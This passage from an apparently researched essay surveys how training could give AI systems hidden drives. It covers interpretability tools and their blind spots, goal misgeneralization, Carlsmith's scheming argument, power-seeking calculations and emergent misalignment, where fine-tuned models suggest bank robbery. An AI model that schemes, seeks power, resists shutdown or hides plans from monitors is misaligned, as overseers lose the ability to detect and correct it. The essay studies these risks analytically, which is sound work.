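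Engineers make this kind of guess on a large scale with a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network. They train it to rebuild the first network's activity as a sum of patterns, with a penalty for using many patterns at once, but they don't specify what the patterns should be. Afterwards, people or another AI system read the passages that activate each pattern most strongly and name it. Anthropic found more than 30 million of these patterns, or features, in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei's examples include one for genres of music that express discontent.

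A feature's name is only a hypothesis about what it does, which researchers can test by steering. They add or subtract the feature's pattern, as in Lindsey's experiments with injected thoughts, and watch how the model's behaviour changes. When Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

Steering can also help explain a mistake. Transluce, an independent research lab, examined the parts of a small Llama model that were most active when it claimed that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Some of them had previously responded to the attacks of 11 September, to dates and to Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activity for dates and verses, the model gave the right answer. Yudkowsky, who saw the demonstration, writes in If Anyone Builds It that he applauded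 hard, but adds that the same bug would have been trivial to fix in a five-line program. One weakness of steering is that a strong enough push can make a network do things it would never otherwise do.

Tracing follows a chain of features from the prompt to the answer. Researchers estimate how much each active feature contributes to features in later layers, drop the weak links and draw the rest as a diagram. Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" activates "Austin". The model therefore uses an intermediate step that does not appear in its output. According to *J-Space* (2026), an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, Lindsey and colleagues traced hidden multi-step reasoning, planning in poetry and multilingual circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku in their 2025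 Anthropic paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

Each diagram explains one answer to one prompt. When Amodei wrote, researchers had found only a few such circuits, by hand, and he expected a model to contain millions.

### Representations a model can put into words

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a method for finding the concepts a model could talk about, whether or not it mentions them. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they call it the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, after the Jacobian, a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly.

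The method starts with the activity at some middle layer. The researchers calculate how a tiny change there would alter the activity at the final layer, for the current word and for every later word in the passage. They average this over a thousand passages, which gives one table for each layer:

J = average of (change in final activity ÷ change in middle activity)

Multiplying a middle layer's activity by J, then applying the model's usual last step for turning activity into words, gives a score for every word in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those that the activity would, on average, make the model more likely to say at some point. Averaging picks out words the model is generally more ready to say, which may not include the word it is about to say.

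One of their prompts is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answers 8 without mentioning spiders, but "spider" appears in the middle layers' readout. When the researchers replaced the spider pattern with the ant pattern, the answer changed to 6. On 50 such two-step questions, swapping the unspoken concept produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

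Gurnee and colleagues call the set of these word-linked patterns, with only a few active at a time, the J-space. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the network's activity at any layer, but a good deal of reasoning depends on it. To show this, they built probes for the unspoken concept in 90 two-step questions and split each probe into the parts inside and outside the J-space. The inside part held about 10–15% of the probe's variance, yet swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases. Swapping the outside part did so in 28% of cases, and in only 6% when the researchers stopped it from feeding back into the J-space.

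Other tasks bypass the J-space. The researchers showed the model passages with lines of a fixed width. To continue them, the model has to track the number of characters in each line, and it broke its lines in about the right place. But no numbers appeared in the readout, and swapping the J-space patterns for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not change where it broke the line. When the researchers asked the model how long the line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. So the model can use information without having it in the form from which it reports.

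The researchers also removed the strongest J-space patterns throughout a range of layers. Anthropic's plain-language account, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), reports that the model still spoke fluently, judged sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its multi-step reasoning fell to near zero.

This resembles Freud's picture in one respect: a small part of the processing is available for report and a much larger part is not. The larger part seems fairly dull. When Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-space with sparse autoencoder features, most of the features outside it dealt with grammar and bookkeeping. But a drive could be there too. The researchers warn that a bad behaviour that training reinforces often enough might become as automatic as breaking a line, and might then never show up in the readout. They therefore don't claim that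 monitoring the J-space is enough to catch a dangerous plan.

The J-lens can also miss a drive in other ways. It can show only concepts that have a single-word entry in the model's vocabulary, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words that a reader has to connect. The readout is an unordered list, which might contain "user", "deceive" and "protect" without indicating who would deceive whom. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readout is mostly noise, and the researchers don't know whether nothing reportable is there or the method fails at that depth.

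A later paper, *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), describes tests on three other models and concludes that the J-lens can't distinguish a concept the model doesn't hold from one that is "held but idle". A drive that stays inactive until the right opportunity would be idle most of the time, so the J-lens could miss it. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) find that the method favours features they call coherent, roughly those whose influence grows in an organised way as it passes through the network. A feature without this property could presumably affect behaviour and still be hard to see.

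*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) was written at Anthropic's invitation by outside experts, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists behind the theory that inspired the research it discusses. They recall an earlier finding by Lindsey and colleagues that when a language model explains how it added two numbers, its explanation has little to do with how it got the result. They compare this with well-documented cases of people inventing explanations for their own behaviour.

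In his contribution to the Dehaene and colleagues collection, Nanda reports an independent check on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. He reproduced the core claims, but the experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because the model was weaker or his team made mistakes. On two-step questions, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, which suggests his questions were too easy to show real intermediate steps. He expects the J-lens to miss important things and raise false alarms, and would use it more to generate hypotheses about a model's strange behaviour than to confirm them.

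### Disappointments

Nanda's caution partly reflects his own team's experience with sparse autoencoders. In March 2025 the team published negative results from a practical test of detecting harmful intent in users' requests. An ordinary probe on the network's activity did very well, even on kinds of request that were missing from its training examples. Classifiers built from a handful of sparse autoencoder features did noticeably worse on those unfamiliar requests, and the team decided to give this research lower priority. Sparse autoencoders could still help to find hidden drives, because an investigator may not know what to look for, as the probe's makers did. In 2026 Nanda still called sparse autoencoders useful, but "somewhat limited and flawed".

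The features also leave much of the network's activity unexplained. In Anthropic's 2024 work on Claude 3 Sonnet, they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the layer studied, leaving up to 35% unexplained. The researchers also had not found every concept. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so finding 30 million would cover at most 3% of them.

Much of the unexplained activity may be noise, but its size is not a reliable measure of its importance. In the J-space experiments, the patterns that mattered most for the model's reasoning made up a small share of the variance. An investigator who has explained 65% of a network's activity could therefore have explained a larger or smaller share of what determines its behaviour.

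Researchers have clearly succeeded in finding aims that other researchers planted, but planted aims are probably easier to find than natural ones. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows that training a model on a narrow subject strongly biases its activity, so simple tools can reveal what the subject was.

People who agree about all this still disagree about how far the field has to go. If Anyone Builds It offers a guess that interpretability is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to what the big problems in AI require. In 2025 Amodei was willing to bet strongly that within five to ten years interpretability would provide a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced systems, though he feared that powerful AI would arrive first. Neither estimate was calculated. The first premise is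 therefore true in a weaker form than its opening wording suggests. Builders know some of what their process has produced, but they have no complete list and can't tell how much they have yet to find.

### Does Rice's theorem make inspection hopeless?

Some people think that Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, rules out any such inventory. The theorem concerns properties of what a program does rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no general procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. "Never tries to deceive its user" looks like such a property, at least if someone can define it precisely, so the theorem seems to make the search for hidden drives hopeless.

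The theorem's proof starts by supposing that a checker can always tell whether a program ever prints the word "attack". For any program P, we can write a new program that first runs P with its output switched off and then prints "attack". The new program prints the word if and only if P eventually stops, so the checker could tell, for every program P, whether P eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this, so the checker can't exist.

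The theorem rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every possible program, but people can still establish facts about a particular one. Anyone can see that a program whose only instruction is to print "hello" will never print "attack", and engineers routinely prove useful properties of much larger programs. They can also use checkers that sometimes answer "unknown", which the theorem allows.

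An auditor likewise faces a particular network. One pass through it takes a fixed number of steps, so it always finishes. The number of possible inputs is also finite. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces and reads up to 100,000 of them at a time, there are about 10 to the power of 500,000 inputs of full length. In principle, someone could try every input and record what the network does. That task is far too large to carry out in practice, but better methods can reduce it by finding structure that covers many inputs at once.

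The theorem applies more directly to an AI agent that runs in a loop, writes its own programs and has unlimited external memory. There may be no way to settle some questions about such an agent's long-run behaviour. Its builders can still limit its memory and running time, or refuse to deploy a design that they can't check, but they can't expect a single test to work on every possible AI system.

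### Does opacity make hidden drives likely?

Amodei points out that a network's opacity makes it hard to rule out dangerous behaviour and equally hard to find definitive evidence that the danger is real. It is therefore a mistake, and a more common one, to conclude that a network probably has hidden drives just because nobody can read it.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% probability that a network has a hidden drive, then looks at its weights and sees billions of numbers they cannot interpret. The weights of a network without a drive would be just as hard to interpret, so the probability should stay at 10%. Now suppose a test gives a warning for 60% of networks with such a drive and 5% of those without one. A warning would raise the probability to about 57%, and no warning would lower it to about 4.5%. These figures are invented, but whether people start out worried or calm, they have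 no reason to change their minds without a test that responds differently to the two kinds of network.

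## How training could produce drives nobody specified

Networks with very different aims can earn the same score in training, as in the maze with the red doors. This is the main reason to think a trained network could end up with a drive nobody specified, and a video game shows how it happens.

### A coin at the end of every level

In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Suppose that in every training level the coin is at the right-hand end, next to a wall. A network that heads for the coin, one that heads for the wall, and one that just goes right would all score 100%. Training on more levels of the same kind wouldn't separate the three aims, because all three networks would still score 100%. Someone would have to move the coin or change the wall to tell them apart.

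| Aim | Training level | Coin moved to the middle | Coin moved, and a wall the character can walk through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin | Gets the coin | Gets the coin | Gets the coin |
| Go right | Gets the coin | Runs on to the end, unless the coin is in its way | Goes through the wall and keeps going |
| Reach the wall | Gets the coin | Runs on to the end, unless the coin is in its way | Stays at the wall |

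In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated video game levels. The only reward was 10 for getting a coin, which was always at the end of the level. When they put the coin in random places instead, the agent still dodged the enemies and reached the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. They call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent's skills carried over to the new levels but the intended goal did not. This is usually more worrying than the familiar failure in which a system does nothing sensible in a new situation, since an incompetent system can only cause accidents.

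The raw score can hide the problem by looking like partial success. In a rerun that *CoinRun* (2023) describes, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The baseline scored that high because a character crossing the level often bumps into the coin. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

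To test whether their agent was moving right or heading for the end wall, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent walked through it all 114 times it got there. The training method also uses a second component, the critic, which predicts future reward. The critic's predictions were highest when the agent was touching the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. One training run had therefore produced two unintended proxies for the coin, moving right in the agent and reaching the wall in the critic. Anyone who inferred the agent's aim from the critic would have wrongly predicted where it would go.

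The problem was easy to remedy in this case. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, agents became much better at going for it, and more variation helped further. If an agent that ignores the coin and goes right still runs into it about half the time, it would have lost only about 1% of the reward in those runs, yet this was enough to change what the agents learned. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level, and their agent then collected coins wherever they were.

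Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to that corner. Varying the cheese's position around the corner during training helped, but the mouse kept using location as a guide until the area of variation was quite large. In another maze, they trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered, and the agent chose the gem 89% of the time.

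The researchers also wanted a precise way to distinguish a misdirected agent from a confused one. They compare two explanations of the path it takes. One explanation treats it as an agent with a goal and averages over the goals it might have:

P(path | agent) = sum over all goals of P(path | goal) × P(goal)

The other explanation treats it as a device, with a fixed set of responses to whatever is in front of it, and averages over the possible sets in the same way. Goal misgeneralization has occurred if the reward is low in the new setting and the agent explanation fits better on average. They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid, using paths built to illustrate each kind of failure. When a path led efficiently to the place where the goal used to be, the probability that it came from an agent was 0.9999. When a path wandered at random until it hit a memorised route, the probability was 0.07.

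This is close to a quantitative version of Dennett's test. But the calculation quickly becomes impossible for larger systems, and nobody has a good list of the goals a language model might have.

These experiments used small networks, in games that the researchers had altered to produce the effect. They show that ordinary training can produce a persistent tendency towards an outcome nobody specified, even when the reward is exactly what the builders intended. They do not show that the agents searched through plans, as Hubinger and colleagues' mesa-optimizers would. There is more disagreement about whether to expect such tendencies in much more capable systems, and whether they would lead to anything more harmful than an agent running past a coin.

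### Counting the drives that fit

The coin example has three obvious candidate aims. For a language model trained on a wide range of tasks, an enormous number of aims could fit the training, and the developers would have intended only a few of them. According to the counting argument, training will therefore probably produce an aim they didn't intend.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, applies this to systems that perform well in training in order to gain power later, which he calls schemers. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins within each training episode. To do well without scheming, the model needs a fairly specific goal, such as gold coins, something that nearly always goes with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal. If it wants to maximize paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, and it understands that it is in training,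 it has a reason to collect coins now so that training doesn't change its goal. Many more goals would therefore lead to scheming than to good performance without it, provided that scheming works.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quentin Pope object that similar reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn to add. There are 100 million pairs of numbers with up to four digits, and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999 to the power of 100 million ways to assign an answer to every pair. If a network trains on 992 of these problems, 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008 of these assignments get all 992 right, and almost all of those give nonsense answers to the remaining problems. But networks trained on addition problems do learn to solve new ones.

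Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do well on the training examples and badly on others. The weights of these networks are often close to those of networks that do well on both. Ordinary training nevertheless produced a network that was right on 98.5% of new examples.

Belrose and Pope criticize the principle of indifference, which assigns every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour one. The result depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. If the two options are that a network schemes or that it doesn't, the rule gives scheming a 50% probability, but a finer division gives a different answer. Training also doesn't choose at random among the networks that fit the training data.

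Carlsmith had already recognized much of this difficulty. He notes that most arrangements of car parts are not a car, but people still build cars. Suppose there were 2^100 schemers for every non-schemer, and each step of training could halve the possibilities. Then 100 steps in the right direction would overcome the difference, and a large training run has far more steps than that. He also imagines predicting where Bob will eat in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If Bob prefers Mexican food, the ratio may hardly matter.

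So he relies on what he calls a "hazy" counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, and without a good reason to think that training avoids them all, he thinks the possibility deserves substantial weight. Belrose and Pope reply that people could once have used the same argument to predict that networks would memorise their training examples and learn nothing general, and that experience has shown this prediction to be wrong.

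Their comparison shows that counting alone is a poor guide, but it doesn't show that training favours the intended aim. Networks learn addition because training tends to find regular patterns. "Go right" is also a regular pattern, and probably easier to learn than "find the coin". Langosco and colleagues expect proxies to be easier to learn when they depend on simpler features or give more frequent signs of progress. The tendency that keeps networks from learning nonsense may therefore also lead them to learn the wrong goal.

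The same experiment is also evidence against the most pessimistic version of the counting argument. When the researchers moved the coin in 2% of the levels, the agents mostly learned to go for the coin, even though countless peculiar rules would still have fitted the training data, such as going for the coin only in levels that resembled those 2%. Asking which unintended aims are easy to learn and well rewarded is therefore more useful than asking how many there are.

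It is unclear whether training favours scheming. Training might find a schemer more easily because its goal can be very simple. But a schemer also has to work out that performing well serves that goal and keep checking for opportunities to defect, and this extra reasoning could lower its score. Carlsmith guesses that the extra reasoning hurts a schemer's chances more than the simple goal helps them. Belrose and Pope add that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, while a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically in response to a subtle sign that it could get away with defecting.

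Carlsmith's estimate is about 25% for a goal-directed model that understands its situation, is somewhat more capable than a human, and was trained by standard methods on long real-world tasks. This is his personal judgement. A drive like the coin agent's requires much less, since a system can pursue the wrong thing without knowing that it is in training or planning to deceive.

### Is there a goal to get wrong?

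Belrose and Pope have a deeper objection to picturing an AI system as a general ability to achieve things plus a separate slot that could hold any goal. Keeping such a slot would be inefficient, because the system would have to maintain skills for goals it doesn't have. They expect training to produce a collection of habits suited to particular contexts, which may or may not be useful to describe as a goal.

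Belrose and Pope doubt that even an explicit internal objective would have the feared effect. Suppose a hospital's planning system asks a language model for many possible plans for an operation, scores each one for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the lowest. They think a powerful enough version would be more likely to find plans that fool the scoring program, such as endlessly cleaning the operating room and never operating, than to blackmail the hospital's managers into cancelling all surgery. The scoring program was trained on past medical plans, and nothing in them would make it rate blackmail as especially safe.

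This is a good reason not to assume that every system with an internal score will try to take over the world. But the system in the example would still do something nobody wanted, and a patient would not get an operation. The example also involves a system that only ranks plans written by something else. A system that builds its own plans and checks how they would turn out in the world might find more effective ways to reduce lawsuits.

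Belrose and Pope compare the belief in exact inner goals with a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A frog snaps at flies, but it would have eaten just as well if it were aiming at small black dots, because the dots in its environment are usually flies. Natural selection therefore could not have favored one aim over the other. They answer that this doesn't matter, since selection only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. That is a fair account of what success requires, but the developers of a widely used AI system can't foresee every situation it will meet.

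### Means that serve almost any end

A drive might also appear because it helps a system pursue its other goals, whatever they are. Bostrom expects systems to preserve themselves and acquire resources for this reason. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had already made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and he also expected systems to resist changes to their goals. Even if nobody gave it a survival instinct, a chess program that can plan would have a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it can't win games when it is off.

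Suppose a system will get result A if it lets someone switch it off, but can later choose between B and C if it stays on. If each of the three results is equally likely to be its favourite, there is a two-in-three chance that it has a reason to stay on. If staying on gives it 99 results to choose from instead of two, the chance rises to 99 in 100.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to work out what rational agents would tend to choose if their desires were random. He found biases towards choices that leave more choices for later, towards leaving less to chance, and towards keeping one's present desires. He did not find a general bias towards the other things on Bostrom's list, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. He concluded that the results at best weakly support the idea that superhuman AI would probably cause a catastrophe.

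The calculation above favours survival partly because it treats being switched off as a single outcome. But the world could go on in countless ways afterwards, and a system with random desires might care a great deal about which one happens. The assumption of random desires also has the same problem as the counting argument, since training does not produce desires at random. A system trained to get results over many years, for example, may have more use for resources than one with random desires.

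A system that has a reason to seek power may still decide against it. In a later essay, Carlsmith says the decision depends on how satisfied the system is with what it can get by behaving, how averse it is to the steps involved, how bad it would be to try and fail, and how much it would gain from success. Suppose a system values behaving at 90, a successful bid for power at 100 and a failed bid at 0. The bid is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 90%. If the system also dislikes lying enough to take 15 points off any plan that involves it, no dishonest plan is worthwhile, even one that is certain to work. An honest plan that is certain to work would still be worthwhile, because it would gain the system 10 points over behaving.

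The argument from useful means is therefore strongest for a system powerful enough to take control easily, and much weaker for one whose options people can still restrict. It also depends on how far ahead the system's aims reach, because power takes time to acquire and use. Carlsmith expects long-term aims mainly because companies will want some systems to pursue results over years. He points out that such systems need not care about the whole future of the universe, and that there is little commercial demand for ones that do.

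Training can also turn a useful means into an aim without any planning. Langosco and colleagues built a maze containing keys and chests. The agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. They then tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the collected keys displayed in the corner of the screen. This is a small-scale drive to acquire resources, and it came from the shortage of keys in training.

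### Grown, not crafted

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training will produce aims that are strange as well as unintended. *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes modern AI systems as "grown, rather than crafted", which leaves open what produces their good behaviour. One system might really be trying to help its users. Another might have a mixture of odd drives that lead to helpfulness under normal conditions and to something else under abnormal ones. Both would seem helpful to most users on most days.

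*If Anyone Builds It* compares a friendly chatbot to one that plays a grizzled sea captain. Playing the captain doesn't turn the model into one, so playing a kind assistant need not make it kind. To judge whether a model is kind or only playing the part, the book looks at how models behave in unusual situations, and it lists many cases of bad behaviour. It gives particular weight to chatbots that encourage users' delusions, even though the same chatbots will explain, if asked, that this is harmful. The book admits that nobody can yet tell whether these chatbots are failing to apply what they know in the middle of a long conversation or pursuing something other than the user's good.

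Yudkowsky and Soares expect the difference to matter more as systems become smarter, because a smarter system has more options and will meet more situations unlike its training. They support this with a comparison to human evolution. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that they use the comparison in place of a testable theory. The objection is partly justified, since "strange drives" is loose enough to fit almost any failure. But the coin and the keys are actual examples of aims that looked right in training and later proved different from the intended ones, so the argument does not depend on the comparison alone.

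Carlsmith objects that people who worry about alignment often treat bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence of alien drives, but do not treat good behaviour there as evidence against them. If bad behaviour raises the probability of such drives, good behaviour must lower it, though perhaps by less. Models often do follow instructions sensibly in situations their training did not include.

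Carlsmith also gives a reason to expect training to produce fairly human motives. A language model learns concepts such as honesty and helpfulness from human writing before developers start to shape its behaviour. It could understand honesty without caring about it, but having the concept early makes it more likely that developers' training will lead the model to act on it. When Carlsmith wrote, the misbehaviour he knew of mostly served recognisable aims, such as finishing a task, being helpful, playing a character or perhaps surviving. He had not seen a system go rogue in pursuit of a truly strange long-term goal, though he warned that this could change fast. He still thought it quite plausible that the motives of the systems of the time would look very strange to anyone who fully understood them.

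Yudkowsky and Soares connect strange drives to disaster by arguing that a system with many preferences will probably have at least one that can never be fully satisfied, so more matter and energy would always help. This depends heavily on the number of preferences. If each had an independent 5% chance of being insatiable, the chance of at least one insatiable preference would be 92% in a system with 50 preferences but only 14% in a system with three. Carlsmith finds no strong argument that AI systems will have a great many separate drives. Even if one drive is insatiable, others may outweigh it, as the aversion to lying did in the earlier calculation.

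### Can a machine have drives without natural selection?

Some scientists think all of this is wrong about where drives come from. The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that people who fear an AI takeover are projecting an alpha male's psychology onto intelligence in general. LeCun co-wrote the Scientific American essay that made a similar case on the grounds that AI did not evolve by natural selection. On this view, a machine can be intelligent without wanting anything, and it will have no drives unless someone installs them.

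Tooby, an evolutionary psychologist, argued in an essay first published in 2015 that natural selection built animal brains to control action, which makes animals what he calls motivated intelligences capable of taking action. AI systems, he wrote, were at most trivially motivated, had no motives connected to a comprehensive picture of the world, and could take only a few kinds of action, such as running a refinery or turning a furnace on and off. He compared them to Buddhas who contemplate without desire. He thought it would be possible but insane to turn them into creatures "seething with desire", and that the foreseeable danger was people using machines to dominate others.

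This objection is right about particular animal drives, such as jealousy or a wish for offspring. But reinforcement learning also selects for tendencies, as natural selection does. It gave the coin agent a tendency to go right and the maze agent a tendency to collect surplus keys, though nobody specified either.

Reinforcement learning can produce a limited kind of self-preservation. The coin agent received no reward for staying alive, but it learned to avoid enemies because a dead character collects no coins. This tendency applied to dangers inside the game, and there is no reason to think the agent would have resisted someone unplugging the computer, because nothing like that had ever affected its score. An agent trained on long tasks in which interruptions led to failure might learn to avoid interruptions more broadly, possibly including being switched off.

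The reply to Pinker, LeCun and Tooby therefore applies only to the tendencies that training rewards and to what those tendencies become in new situations. It doesn't justify expecting the full set of animal drives, because natural selection always favours survival and reproduction, whereas developers choose what to reward and can penalise a tendency once they notice it. The reply also doesn't cover drives that a language model picks up by imitating human writing.

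Developers may also install drives on purpose, because a system that keeps working towards a result without supervision is more useful. Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, agrees with Tooby that today's language models are passive and lack the internal drives of animals. But he thinks a robot waiter or nursing-home attendant would need to motivate itself, because otherwise it would keep asking for instructions and make bad choices in unexpected situations. He also claims that any general intelligence needs a hierarchy of drives rooted in self-preservation. This claim is weaker than the one about usefulness. A robot could keep doing its job without caring what happens to it afterwards, and his examples of general intelligence are animals, which all evolved by natural selection.

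### Are strange motives dangerous motives?

A system might still be safe even if training gives it strange motives. Carlsmith's later essay defends this possibility against Yudkowsky and Soares. He accepts that a system pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals with enormous power could produce a future that people would find worthless. But instead of a system whose goals have to be exactly right, he wants people to build one that follows instructions and rejects opportunities to seize power. He thinks such a system could be safe even if its motives were far from human.

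His example is an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. Such a system would be dangerous only if the two concepts differed in a situation where dishonesty would do serious harm. Similarly, two people can disagree about whether some bizarre hypothetical statement is a lie and both still be trustworthy in practice. Image classifiers recognise cats differently from how people do, which is why certain altered pictures fool them and don't fool people, but they are still reliable enough for many uses, including on photographs unlike those in their training.

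Carlsmith thinks that small errors in a concept matter more when a system tries to maximise something than when it uses the concept to rule actions out. A program with a slightly wrong idea of cats might sort almost all photographs correctly, but if someone asked it to create the most cat-like image possible, the result might look nothing like a cat, because maximising leads to the cases where the concept is most wrong. An AI system that avoids dishonest actions would use its idea of honesty more like the sorting program, to reject some options before choosing among the rest. A hidden drive would then be less dangerous if it affected only the system's choice among acceptable options.

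This depends on the system rejecting bad options strongly and broadly enough. A system that has to make money without lying may find a harmful way to do so that involves no lies, and blocking that way may only lead it to another. If its dislike of lying is too weak, a large enough profit will outweigh it, but if the dislike is too strong, the system may become too cautious to be useful. Carlsmith thinks these problems would remain even if the system had perfectly human concepts, so making its motives more human would not be enough to make it safe.

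Carlsmith acknowledges that the comparison with image classifiers also has limits. A scheming system would behave well in tests so that people would trust it later, which a classifier does not do. A system that could destroy the world also has to be much more reliable than one that sorts photographs. Carlsmith is more hopeful about moderately capable systems, because people could still restrict what they do and test them at the same level of ability they would have in use. He hopes such systems could help researchers find a better way to build the more powerful ones. If superhuman systems still had strange and poorly understood motives, he thinks relying on them to turn down power might work but would be extremely dangerous.

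## What has been found in trained language models

The agents that ran past coins and hoarded keys were small networks playing simple games. Language models are much larger and far more widely used, and researchers have found several tendencies in them that nobody specified. It is harder to tell whether any of these is a drive, because a language model can behave badly without steering towards any particular outcome.

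### Three explanations for one bad answer

Suppose a chatbot that normally gives sound advice tells a user to rob a bank. It may have a lasting drive to harm people, which it acts on whenever it can. It may be playing a persona, such as a fictional villain, triggered by something in the conversation or in recent training. Or it may be incoherent, so that the bad answer was one of many varied answers it could have given, and the user would probably get a different one by asking again.

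| Explanation | Result that would favour it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting drive | The same outcome keeps coming about in unrelated tasks and under different instructions, and the system finds new routes when something blocks it | The behaviour disappears when someone changes the framing |
| Persona | The behaviour comes and goes with cues for a character, and strengthening or weakening the internal pattern for that character changes it | The behaviour continues when nothing evokes the character |
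| Incoherence | Repeating the same situation gives scattered outcomes, and averaging many attempts removes most of the error | The errors mostly point the same way |

The explanations can overlap, since a model may play one persona almost all the time, and a system with a real drive may still pursue it clumsily.

### Bad code and bad characters

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several language models, which means they trained finished models a little further on a small set of examples, in this case 6,000 requests for Python code with answers that contained security holes. Afterwards the models wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in an open-weight coding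 model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear in models trained on secure code, or when the training examples presented the insecure code as educational. The second comparison is more informative because it suggests that the malicious answers came from something the code implied about its writer, rather than from the bad code itself.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. They asked each copy 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. An answer counted as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. The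 copies trained on incorrect answers became misaligned in every subject, and those trained on correct answers did not. When a user needed money quickly, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* attributes the effect to fine-tuning wearing away a model's safety training. Wang and colleagues' results suggest this can't be the whole explanation. They repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, it scored 7% on the misalignment test because of a few narrow problems. After fine-tuning, it was about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version.

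Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment with reinforcement learning. A grader rewarded o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, for giving inaccurate answers. The model became broadly misaligned even though a reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written example. They infer that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already contains a representation of it. In some of its written reasoning, the model mentioned a character, such as a "bad boy persona".

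Researchers looked for an internal representation that controls misalignment by using a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activity before and after the fine-tuning that made it misaligned. From 2.1 million features, they picked 1,000 whose activity had risen, steered the model with each one, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. In ordinary text, the strongest of these was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others were active on sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona pattern to an ordinary GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned copies suppressed their misbehaviour.

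Narrow training could have a broad effect because a model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining. Fine-tuning on bad advice would then strengthen the characters who give such advice, along with their other traits.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering a single feature in a well-behaved model made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. They then searched a million web documents for the sources of the features that controlled the behaviour and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination, which suggests that the tendency came from stories people write.

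A feature found in a misaligned model might be a result of the misalignment rather than a cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) therefore describes extracting the persona patterns before any harmful training, and comparing the effects of changing them with the effects of changing random patterns of matching size. This method makes it more plausible that the patterns are a cause.

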